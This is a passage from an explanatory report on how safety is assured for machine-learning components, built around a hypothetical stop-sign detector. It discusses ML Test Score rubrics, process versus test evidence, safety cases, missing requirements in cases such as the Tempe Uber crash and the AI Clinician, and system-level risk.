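- Monitoring: for example, whether the model receives inputs computed in the same way in use as in training.

A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. The lowest group total becomes the score:

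ML Test Score = min(data, model development, infrastructure, monitoring)

Suppose the developers of the stop-sign detector earned 5, 6, 5.5 and 1 points in these groups (invented figures). Their score would be the lowest of the four, 1, which Google interprets as a sign of possible serious holes in the system's reliability. Only better monitoring would raise it. Breck and colleagues chose the minimum for this reason, though they recognised that it hides some of the work individual engineers do.

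They interviewed 36 Google teams about their systems. More than half the teams had done at least some work on most of the tests, but no test was in place at more than 80% of them. The interviews also revealed specific gaps:

- One team discovered a thousand-line file of untested code that created its model's inputs.
- Another had no way to notice if its worldwide service began to give poor predictions in a single country.
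- A team working on speech was confident that its system could not be biased, because it handled only sound waves. Asked whether it worked well for African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had not considered this.

Several teams had also assumed that the owners of a larger system, which supplied their data or delivered their predictions, would notice any problems. Breck and colleagues warn that the larger system's checks may not meet the smaller system's needs.

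Perhaps the most important test was also one of the least used. It checks for differences between the inputs a model receives in training and in use, which had caused problems for many teams. For the stop-sign detector, such a difference could arise if the car's software resized images slightly differently from the training software. Breck and colleagues attribute the low uptake partly to the test's difficulty and expect shared software platforms to help. They estimated that a hypothetical team using Google's TFX platform as recommended would already count as "reasonably tested". A shared platform can spread good practice quickly, but the estimate also means that a team can get a respectable score before anyone has looked closely at its particular model.

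The rubric worked less well for teams that used only images or audio, who felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them. The stop-sign detector would have the same problem. Breck and colleagues reply that people can still inspect the raw images, which may reveal unrealistic backgrounds that happen to correlate with the correct label.

These findings are good evidence that a list of questions can uncover neglected work, but much weaker evidence that a higher score means a more reliable system. The rubric's designers checked their interpretation of the scores against people's general impressions of some internal systems, but did not compare the scores with records of failures. They also conducted the interviews and worked for the same company as the teams.

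### Comparisons on the same component

None of these four projects both graded a component on a scoring rubric and built a safety case for it. Rees's *A Discussion and Evaluation of the use of Eliminative Argumentation* compares methods on a single system, the CERN protection system, but the alternatives are other ways of assessing hazards and risks. The four projects differ in the system, the people and the definition of a problem, so they cannot show which approach finds more problems for the same effort.

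A fair trial would give two separate teams the same detector and documents, have one use a maturity scale and the other a safety case, and compare what each found with faults the organisers already knew about. SMIRK would be a suitable subject because its materials are public. Google's rubric includes a test on important subsets of the data, and an assessor using it would find that the team had measured SMIRK's results for men, women and children separately. An assessor who gave credit for those measurements without reading them closely would not notice the high miss rate for men. The reviewers of the safety case had the same figures, and the published paper still concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

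## Does a rigorous process show that the model is right?

Records of training, reviews and data checks are process evidence of how carefully developers made a learned component, while test results are product evidence of how the finished component behaves. The two can support different conclusions about whether to rely on the component. The SMIRK team followed all six stages of AMLAS, but their safety cage discarded far more correct detections of men than of women, and only the test results showed this.

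### Failure rates too low to test

The best argument for relying on process is that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate a very low failure rate. The earlier calculation for test miles also works for signs. Suppose the stop-sign detector misses each sign with probability p, independently of the others, so that it finds all of n signs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on p after a perfect record. When p is small, the limit is:

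p ≈ 3/n

| Signs tested, with none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 20,000 | About 1 in 6,700 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The formula applies only if the trials are independent and resemble conditions on the roads where the car will drive. Three thousand video frames of ten signs are not 3,000 independent trials, and the verification images in AMLAS are deliberately difficult, so they do not resemble those conditions.

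Some systems must fail so rarely that testing cannot confirm they meet the requirement. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, even if its design tolerates faults. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), warns that the required levels are often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate. If testing cannot confirm the required rate, the main remaining reason to believe a system meets it is that the developers worked carefully enough to leave very few faults.

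The limits of testing do not make process evidence any stronger. Engineers have no trusted way to convert a development record into a failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development measures, such as how fast a team finds defects, because the available methods did not give results "in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood finds in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

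The argument also applies less to the detector than to the whole car. A few thousand signs can be enough to test whether the detector finds 999 of every 1,000, whereas testing a claim about the car's rate of serious crashes could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but not all, so standards are unlikely to require such measurement. A team that only follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. A carmaker that can measure its detector's miss rate should do so, whatever its process score.

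### What a good process leaves open

Training involves chance, so the same process can produce detectors that behave differently. In the illustrative AMLAS example, three candidates came from the same team and data, but one missed a sign in 2% of frames and another in 4.5%. An assessor looking only at the process would have given them the same grade.

A process grade also does not give the size of the error. Oberkampf and colleagues expect a simulation's accuracy to improve in most cases as its PCMM scores rise, but warn that the two do not correspond one to one. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) points out that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so developers must state exactly what they claim. A maturity level does not refer to any particular behaviour, unlike a claim such as "finds the sign by 50 metres", which a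 test can address.

Some traditional signs of careful software work are also uninformative for neural networks. Testers of conventional software measure coverage, the share of the program's structure that their tests have exercised. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single photograph can give 100% coverage. That result would not show how the detector handles any other photograph.

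### Do capability scores predict results?

A process score could still be useful if projects with higher scores reliably produced better results. *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measure of Software Requirements Analysis Process Capability* (El Emam and Birk, 1999) tested this for requirements analysis, the part of conventional software development in which a team works out what the software must do. ISO/IEC 15504 was then an emerging standard that graded the capability of each software process from level 0 to level 5.

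The study covered 56 projects in 29 organisations across 12 countries. Assessors rated each project on five attributes from the first three levels, and El Emam and Birk added these ratings to get a capability score between 5 and 20. The assessment's sponsor, or a manager or senior engineer the sponsor chose, then judged each project excellent, good, fair or poor on six performance measures.

The table gives the correlation between capability and each measure. A correlation of 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. The signs are reversed from the original study, which coded "excellent" as 1 and "poor" as 4, so a positive number here means that higher capability went with better performance.

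| Measure | Up to 50 IT staff (22 projects) | More than 50 IT staff (34 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the budget | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Meeting the schedule | 0.27 | −0.22 |
| Customer satisfaction | −0.21 | 0.06 |
| Satisfying the specified requirements | −0.30 | −0.26 |
| Staff productivity | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Staff morale | −0.17 | 0.31 |

Only the relationship with productivity in larger organisations was statistically significant. It was strong, and El Emam and Birk suggest that better requirements work saved these teams from redoing work. The most relevant measure for safety is whether the software satisfied its requirements, and this had a slightly negative correlation in both groups. The samples are too small to suggest that a better process did harm, but the results don't support the idea that it helped. To explain this, El Emam and Birk suggest that other steps, such as checking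 the finished software, may also have to be good.

Even the productivity result has limits. It rests on the opinions of people who had sponsored the assessments. A well-run company might also have both good processes and productive staff without one causing the other. Some organisations contributed several projects, so the 56 results are not fully independent.

Earlier research, which El Emam and Birk review, was mostly favourable. In one survey, organisations with higher scores on the Capability Maturity Model reported better product quality, productivity and punctuality, but not significantly better budget control. A study inside one company linked the model's practices to fewer defects in delivered software, after allowing for project size and staff ability. Another, of 15 projects in one organisation, found no strong relationship. El Emam and Birk warn that the published studies are probably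 a biased sample, because many people have a commercial interest in process assessment and may not publish disappointing results.

Most of these studies also used a combined score for several processes, which can hide the fact that only one of them matters. Suppose k processes have an average correlation r with performance and an average correlation c with each other. If each process has equal weight, the correlation between their combined score and performance is:

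R = k × r / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

El Emam and Birk give an example with five processes and c = 0.3. One process has a correlation of 0.95 with performance and the other four have correlations of only 0.25, so r is 0.39 and R is about 0.6. The combined score looks like a good predictor, which might be enough for a customer choosing between suppliers. But a team trying to improve couldn't tell from the score that it should put most of its effort into one process.

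All this evidence concerns conventional software from the 1990s or earlier, and much of it is about cost and speed. It gives some reason to expect fewer defects from a mature organisation, but very little reason to infer from a learned component's process score that the component rarely makes dangerous errors.

### Putting test results into a safety case

Product evidence has its own weaknesses, and a safety case can account for some of them numerically. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show how, using a hypothetical stop-sign detector for German public roads. The target is for the detector to miss no more than 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning, and the team wants 99.99% confidence that it meets this target.

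The team has 100,000 test images of stop signs. A detector that exactly met the target would miss 200 of them on average, so the team's detector must miss fewer than 149 to reach the required confidence. This assumes that the images are representative, all the labels are right, and the car only drives in the conditions the images represent.

Kläs and colleagues then drop the last assumption. The car may cross into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. Let m be the upper limit on the miss rate from the tests, and u the share of use outside the intended conditions. Nobody can test every possible situation outside those conditions, so the calculation assumes that the detector always fails there:

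m(1 − u) + u ≤ 0.002

If u is 0.0005, m can be no more than about 0.0015. Wrong labels lower this limit further because they can make a miss look like a correct answer. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and every wrong label hides a miss, the team must subtract another 0.001 from the limit.

Safeguards in the car can recover some of this margin. Suppose the detector measures its uncertainty and alerts the car to at least 30% of its misses. Suppose also that satellite positioning shows when the car has left Germany, and that driving outside Germany accounts for half of the use outside the intended conditions.

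| What the calculation includes | Highest acceptable limit from tests, labels all correct | With 1 label in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also warnings about possible misses | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also satellite positioning | 0.25% | 0.15% |

In the second row, wrong labels lower the acceptable limit from 0.15% to 0.05%. With 100,000 images, the team could accept only about 25 misses instead of about 106. So the same test report might support the claim in one safety case and fall well short in another.

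The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since a detector would probably recognise many French stop signs. But u is partly an expert's guess about the future, so the final figure is less objective than it looks. Kläs and colleagues also advise against quantifying how well more sophisticated methods detect unfamiliar conditions, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended use. They recommend such methods only as an extra defence.

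Their safety case separates process evidence from product evidence. They argue in one branch that the team has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and in the other that the detector meets the numerical target. Careful design and training help the detector reach the target, but do not count as evidence that it has.

Process evidence is still necessary in the second branch, because the test result means little unless the images were new to the detector, representative and correctly labelled. A reviewer can judge this only by finding out how the team collected and checked the images. The numerical claim therefore depends more on how carefully the team tested the detector than on how carefully they built it.

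### Where the main methods and standards stand

PCMM is mainly a process scale. AMLAS uses both kinds of evidence but rests its main claim on the test results.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI safety in road vehicles, also gives guidance on both the whole life of an AI system and the argument that the system is safe. It was still a proposal when Kläs and colleagues listed it among the efforts to use assurance cases for AI components, and ISO published it in 2024.

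Aviation's planned standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, focuses more on process. It sets objectives for a learned component's requirements, data, training and verification, and requires more evidence where a failure would be more serious. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the approach as also performance-based, with thresholds and acceptable errors.

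According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasises development over evaluation of the finished component. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties of the trained model, such as precision, expected error and sensitivity to small changes in input, and to show that the deployed system meets them. This is reasonable, because a developer could meet every objective for data and training and still produce a model that is too sensitive to glare.

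The standard is late. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and had not responded to the public comments as of September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

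The first edition will cover only components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into use. It will also exclude levels A and B, the two most critical of aviation's design assurance levels, because the committee could not agree on guidance for them. The failure rates required at these levels are the hardest to test, so the argument for relying on process should be strongest there. Aviation regulators accept that argument for conventional software under DO-178C, but not yet for learned components. A review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found no single method that meets all the objectives for certification; mathematical proof, monitoring in operation and limits on the system's design each meet only some of them.

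## Which approach reveals a wrong or missing safety requirement?

Test results can show whether a component meets its requirements, but a component that meets a wrong requirement can still be dangerous. Suppose engineers require the stop-sign detector to find every sign by the time the car is 30 metres away. They assume that the car travels at 50 km/h, takes one second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², so that it stops in 30 metres. On a slippery wet road, the same car might manage only 2.7 m/s² and need about 50 metres. A detector that finds every sign at exactly 30 metres would pass every test, and the car would cross the line at about 37 km/h. (All these figures are invented.)

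A requirement can also be too loose. In the AMLAS example, the detector must find stop signs in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres. If the engineers pool the frames from all signs, a detector could meet this requirement by finding 19 out of 20 signs in all their frames and never finding the other. Burton (2022) notes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that a requirement may need to limit how errors are distributed as well as their average rate, for example by setting a maximum number of errors in a row.

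### Why learned components invite these errors

Burton gives "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example of a superficial requirement. Engineers still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how well hidden the person can be, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. The training data determine whatever the engineers leave unstated.

Labels can contain a decision that nobody meant to make. Suppose labellers draw boxes only around stop signs on fixed poles, because their instructions don't mention the signs that construction workers hold. The detector may learn to ignore hand-held signs. If the labellers followed the same instructions for the test images, the test would count each ignored sign as a correct answer. The requirements wouldn't mention hand-held signs, so a reviewer would have to look at the labels to discover the problem.

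### Burton's causal model

Burton traces failures of learned components through a chain of causes. For the stop-sign detector, it might run as follows:

1. Cause: the training images include very few faded signs at dusk.
2. Insufficiency: the trained model is poor at recognising such signs.
3. Triggering input: the car approaches a faded sign at dusk.
4. Model error: the detector misses the sign.
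5. System failure: later checks, such as a comparison with other sensors, do not make up for the error, and the car fails to stop.

Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector lists under-specification as one cause of missed pedestrians. Engineers can keep such causes from leading to missed pedestrians by improving the data or by adding checks that catch the model's errors. The suggested remedies include a balanced training set, with a measure of how well it covers the operational design domain. This helps if engineers collected too few images of a condition they had listed, but not if they left the condition off the list.

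The mathematics shows why. Burton expresses a safety requirement as a contract. For every input i that satisfies a set of assumptions A, the system's output M(i) must satisfy a set of guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Engineers cannot check every input, so they measure a failure rate on a sample:

failure rate = (inputs that satisfy A but break G) ÷ (inputs that satisfy A)

If G requires only detection at 30 metres, detecting a sign at that distance does not count as a failure, even if it is too late for a wet road. If A covers only dry roads, images of wet roads are excluded from both the numerator and the denominator of the failure rate, however badly the detector performs on them. In either case, the measured failure rate can be zero while the car is unsafe.

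Burton does not develop an argument that the requirements are free from significant errors, despite calling such an argument "an essential part of safety assurance activities". The model is therefore most useful for explaining a failure once engineers know what should count as a failure.

### What a score or an AMLAS argument can find

A wrong requirement does not lower a PCMM score, because the score leaves out adequacy. An assessor could give the top level for validation to a careful measurement of how often the detector finds signs by 30 metres, even if 30 metres is the wrong distance to require. The work needed for that level might still expose the error by chance. It includes tests in directly relevant conditions, so the testers might drive the car in the rain and see it overshoot the line. They would be much less likely to notice the error if they only ran the detector on stored images.

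A later Sandia element rates how completely the customer has specified a simulation's purpose. It comes closer to revealing a wrong or missing requirement, because the assessor has to read the specification. But a specification can give a value for every item and still give the wrong distance.

Under AMLAS, the 30-metre error would probably arise in the analysis of the vehicle's hazards, before the team began work on the model. Paterson and colleagues treat that analysis as largely outside the method. A reviewer can challenge the stated assumption that the resulting requirements are right, but the evidence for it has to come from the safety case for the whole car.

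At stage 2, the team argues that the model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's requirements, but the expert review or simulation supporting that argument can miss the same things the team did. If the engineers who forgot about wet roads also write the simulation, the simulated car will brake only on dry roads and stop in time. Their argument will be consistent and fully supported by evidence but still wrong. Someone who did not write the requirements, such as a brake engineer or a driving instructor, is more likely to notice what is missing.

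### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

People who build a safety case usually start from a claim they hope is true and look for evidence to support it. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise developers to guard against this confirmation bias by vigorously exploring defeaters, the recorded reasons to doubt an argument.

Eliminative argumentation, the method Viger and colleagues used at CERN, consists mainly of this search. The team states a claim, lists reasons why it might be false, called defeaters, and tries to eliminate each one with evidence or a change to the design. Confidence in the claim grows as the team eliminates good reasons for doubt. The table gives three defeaters for the argument that the car will stop at the line because the detector finds every sign by 30 metres.

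| Defeater | What it challenges | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unless the road is wet and the car needs 50 metres | The claim that 30 metres is enough | Require detection at 50 metres, or lower the car's speed in rain |
| Unless the braking tests used only new tyres | The evidence for the stopping distance | Repeat the tests with worn tyres |
| Unless the car loses track of the sign after detecting it | The step from finding the sign to stopping | Test the detector, object database and brakes together |

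The first defeater shows that the requirement itself has to change, which no number of successful tests at 30 metres would have revealed. Some doubts will remain whatever the team does. For example, it may be unable to guarantee that the car will stop on black ice. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to assess how likely and serious each remaining doubt is, decide consciously whether to accept it, and record the decision.

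The method still depends on somebody thinking of the defeater, so a team that never considered wet roads would not write the first row. But it gives the team a reason to keep looking and gives outsiders an easy way to add doubts the team missed, as the expert reviewers did at CERN.

### Tempe: a pedestrian away from a crosswalk

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, exposed a missing requirement. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

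The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how this affected the software. After classifying an object, the software usually assigned it a goal, which for a vehicle was generally to continue along its lane. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk, but it could predict their path from their earlier movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Instead, it switched Herzberg's classification between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time it stopped using the record of her movement. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

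The car's sensors reported no faults, and its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was just under 50 metres from her, travelling at about 72 km/h. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's normal braking limits, so a correct prediction then might have prevented the collision. According to the NTSB, the system detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then it could not avoid hitting her within those limits, and its design ruled out emergency braking merely to make a crash less severe. It relied on the operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and its decision to remove a second operator from the car, so the missing requirement was only one of several contributing factors.

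People crossing away from a crosswalk were a foreseeable hazard on this road. The central reservation had a brick feature that looked like a path, and four signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day along a stretch with no pavement, although a nearby musical event may have raised the number. A reviewer could easily have written the defeater "unless someone crosses away from a crosswalk". Testing only how well the car recognised pedestrians would probably have missed the gap, which was in how the software predicted their movement. After the crash, Uber changed the software to consider an object's tracking history.

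### The AI Clinician: defining an unsafe dose

Medical experts supplied the missing requirements for the AI Clinician, an experimental system for treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The system uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In the original version, the reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and did not identify any particular dose as dangerous.

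Such a rule is hard to write because doctors disagree about the right treatment. They traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that a single target increasingly appears to be inappropriate. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician. From expert opinion and the medical literature, they defined four hazardous decisions:

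- giving little or no fluid and no vasopressors to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure who probably has too little fluid
- giving the maximum dose of fluid to a patient with normal blood pressure who probably has too much already

Adding a penalty for these decisions to the reward and retraining the system reduced the number of hazardous recommendations by only about 6%, from 20,079 to 18,929, on 984,269 recorded decision points. Defining the requirement did, however, make the problem measurable.

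The new requirements may be wrong for some patients. For example, doctors sometimes deliberately keep blood pressure unusually high after a brain haemorrhage. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the available data limited their choice of scenarios, which may appear arbitrary. They also name hazards they left out, such as giving rapid doses of fluid to patients with heart failure. AMLAS required the team to define unsafe treatment, but they needed medical knowledge to do so.

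### The prostate-cancer tool: an incomplete map

According to Paterson and colleagues, deploying the prostate-cancer tool Paige Prostate Suite revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. The tool examines images of biopsy slides and flags those that may contain cancer. It also produces a tissue map that fades out the areas it does not classify as suspicious. The hazard that Paterson and colleagues mention is that the tool correctly flags a slide as cancerous, but the map highlights only part of the tumour.

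*A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025), the original account, suggests that "not identified" is too strong. The developers had already recorded a general hazard of measuring or grading cancer incorrectly, which the deployment team divided into four more specific hazards, including the incomplete map.

The team found this hazard, an incomplete map, by analysis. People with clinical, machine learning and safety backgrounds drew a diagram of how the tool fitted into the hospital's work. For each flow of information, they asked what would happen if it was missing, unintended, early, late or incorrect. They rated an incomplete map as unlikely and its possible harm as minor. Jia and colleagues give real examples of four of their eight hazards, but not of this one.

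Another of their examples is better evidence that events can expose an incomplete requirement. Before the tool had a tissue map, it marked only a single point on each suspicious slide. In an earlier study, it correctly classified a slide as cancerous but marked a benign spot, and a pathologist who had correctly diagnosed cancer changed the diagnosis to benign. A test of how accurately the tool classified slides would have counted its answer as correct. The tissue map reduces this risk by showing all the suspicious areas, but it also introduces the risk that the map is incomplete.

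*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* later covered 1,613 cases at three NHS sites, and pathologists used the tool in 1,049 of them. University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents the results as evidence that such tools can be safe and effective. In the phases where pathologists made a diagnosis before seeing the tool's output, the researchers recorded disagreements about the overall diagnosis and the highest grade of cancer. An incomplete map would not have counted as a disagreement if it affected neither the diagnosis nor the grade.

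## Can a component be judged apart from its system?

The right detection distance for a stop sign depends on the car's speed, brakes and tyres, so a supplier who makes only the detector cannot work it out alone. Yet the supplier may want to sell the same detector to several carmakers. A rating that applied to the detector in any car would save each carmaker from repeating the same tests, and changes elsewhere in the car would not affect it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) points out, however, that engineers would have to recompute a score tied to one car's driving software after even a minor update to that software.

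Safety engineers reply that only a system in an environment can be safe or unsafe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that the dominant approach to AI safety confuses safety with the reliability of a model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) calls safety "emergent", meaning that it arises from how the parts of a system, including the people, interact. An accident can therefore happen even when every part meets its specification. Kroll, Smart and colleagues accept that good test results are necessary but not that they are sufficient to establish safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises the same objection for general-purpose AI, noting that the system relevant to safety is more than the base model.

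### One miss rate, many risks

Suppose the stop-sign detector misses a sign in 5% of frames, and the car has ten frames in which to find each sign. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. If they are fully correlated, so that the detector finds a sign either in every frame or in none, the chance is 0.05, or one in 20.

Real detectors fall between these extremes, but a few persistent failures are enough to cause most of the risk. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the detector never finds it, and the detector misses the others in 4% of frames, independently. It still misses signs in about 5% of frames overall, but the car misses one sign in 100 completely.

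*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) reports long runs of misses in recorded traffic. One detector missed a vehicle directly ahead for 38 frames, about 19 seconds, and another vehicle in the car's lane for about 16 seconds. The scoring rule counts a vehicle as missed if the detector places its centre more than 2 metres off, so the detector may have detected something there.

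The effect of a missed detection also depends on how the rest of the car's software handles it. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of tracking software that assigns a 99.9% probability to a car's existence when the detector loses it for three frames. If the software assumes a 5% miss rate and independent misses, the probability falls to 11%, because three misses in a row would be very unlikely if the car were there. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, the probability is still 87.5%. The first version might therefore discard a real car, even though both versions use the same detector.

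The example now adds a map that lacks 1% of stop signs and assumes the detector misses 5% of signs in every frame. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| How the car uses the detector and the map | Signs the car misses |
|---|---|
| It ignores the map | 5% |
| It stops if either reports a sign, and their failures are unrelated | 0.05% |
| It stops if either reports a sign, but the detector misses every sign the map lacks | 1% |
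| It stops only if both report a sign, and their failures are unrelated | About 6% |

A carmaker worried about false stops might choose the last rule, and adding the map would then make the car miss more signs. The map and the detector may well fail on the same signs, too. For example, a temporary sign at roadworks is probably absent from the map and may also look unusual to the detector.

A car with a worse detector can even be safer. If the detector missed 10% of signs and the map missed 1%, but the car stopped whenever either reported a sign, the car would miss 0.1% of signs, provided the failures were unrelated. A car with no map and a detector that misses 5% of signs would miss far more. Dobbe's earlier *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's general lesson that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

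### Calculating the effect on the car

Engineers can sometimes calculate what a component's errors mean for the vehicle. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, do this for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its detector processes ten laser scans a second. The tracking software forgets the stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses would interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses, and the approach lasts at most 55 frames. If the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the chance of 14 or more misses is:

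P = Σ C(55, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(55 − k), for k from 14 to 55

In tests, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Salay and colleagues raised these rates to 6.7% and 11% to allow for sampling error. The resulting limits on P are about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones, or 1 in 10,000 overall. Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the overall limit, even though their measured miss rate was lower, because the team tested so few crowded frames. More data on crowded scenes would therefore help most.

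The limit for ordinary scenes also depends heavily on the tracking software. If that software dropped a vehicle after five misses instead of nine, ten misses would be enough for a crash, and the limit would rise to about 1 in 300, even though the detector and its score would be unchanged.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector which misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one in every 1,000 stopped cars was never recognised, the risk would be at least ten times their overall limit. On the other hand, they count 14 scattered misses as dangerous, although the tracking software would usually handle them.

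*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates the probability that a car meets a safety requirement. It combines a model of the car's controls with a confusion matrix, which records how often a classifier gives each answer for each type of object. But a confusion matrix contains only average error rates, so it cannot show whether errors persist from frame to frame.

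### Do perception scores predict safe driving?

Another option is to score the detector alone but give more weight to errors that affect driving. Average precision, the usual score, counts a missed parked car in the distance the same as a missed car braking just ahead. Kaul and colleagues instead calculated how hard a car would have to brake for each missed object, and how much it would slow down for each falsely detected object. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for concern. However, their method does not account for lanes, and in one data set about 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical were not in the car's path. They recommend it for finding cases to examine, not for certification.

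Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, measure how detection errors change the planned path. They trained a planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detector's, then compare the predictions:

PKL = Σ D( p(position | true objects) ‖ p(position | detected objects) )

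The sum runs over the next few seconds, and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical. When PKL and standard scores ranked the severity of errors differently, people agreed with the PKL ranking 79% of the time.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested driving safety rather than people's preferences by putting 16 detectors into the same simulated car and counting collisions. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, report a similar comparison that includes their own score. Their score rewards boxes that cover the whole object from the car's viewpoint and do not place it too far away, an error the slightly small box in the AMLAS example made. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with collisions, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

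| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Average precision weighted towards nearby objects | 0.96 | – |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.77 | – |
| nuScenes Detection Score combined with safe box placement | – | 0.93 |

Average precision is a useful but limited guide, since its correlation of 0.70 with collision rates accounts for only about half of their variation. Weighting errors by distance or box placement helped. Measuring the change in the planned path did worse than average precision, although it seems closest to driving. However, Schreier and colleagues tested a simpler measure than PKL. Planner-based measures also give conflicting results. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes one that detects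 serious errors PKL misses.

The high correlations may overstate how well the scores predict driving performance. Schreier and colleagues tested eight detector designs, each at two stages of training, and the half-trained versions probably widened the range of quality. The scores would be less helpful to a carmaker choosing between two good detectors. All 16 detectors worked with the same planner. The simulator supplied the state of the traffic lights, so the results do not cover how well a car obeys signs. Still, scoring a detector took four minutes and a driving test took three days, so the scores are valuable for rejecting poor detectors early.

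A score is not in itself a safety claim. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a single number with five grades, from "insufficient" to "excellent", but cautions that a good result does not guarantee a safe system.

### When the component controls the car

A recorded drive is a reasonable test for a detector partly because the detector's answer in one frame does not change what the camera records next. A learned controller's mistakes can affect the images it receives later. Suppose the carmaker trains a network to steer by copying human drivers. If the network steers badly, the car drifts off-centre, and the next image shows the road from a position that human drivers rarely took. The network is then more likely to make another mistake.

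Suppose it gives one wrong command in 1,000 on recorded drives. Over 100 commands, it would make 0.1 errors on average if it recovered from each one immediately. If the first error left it lost for the rest of the drive, the average would be:

Σ [1 − (1 − 0.001)^t], for t from 1 to 100, or about 4.9

That is 49 times as many errors from a network with the same score on recorded data.

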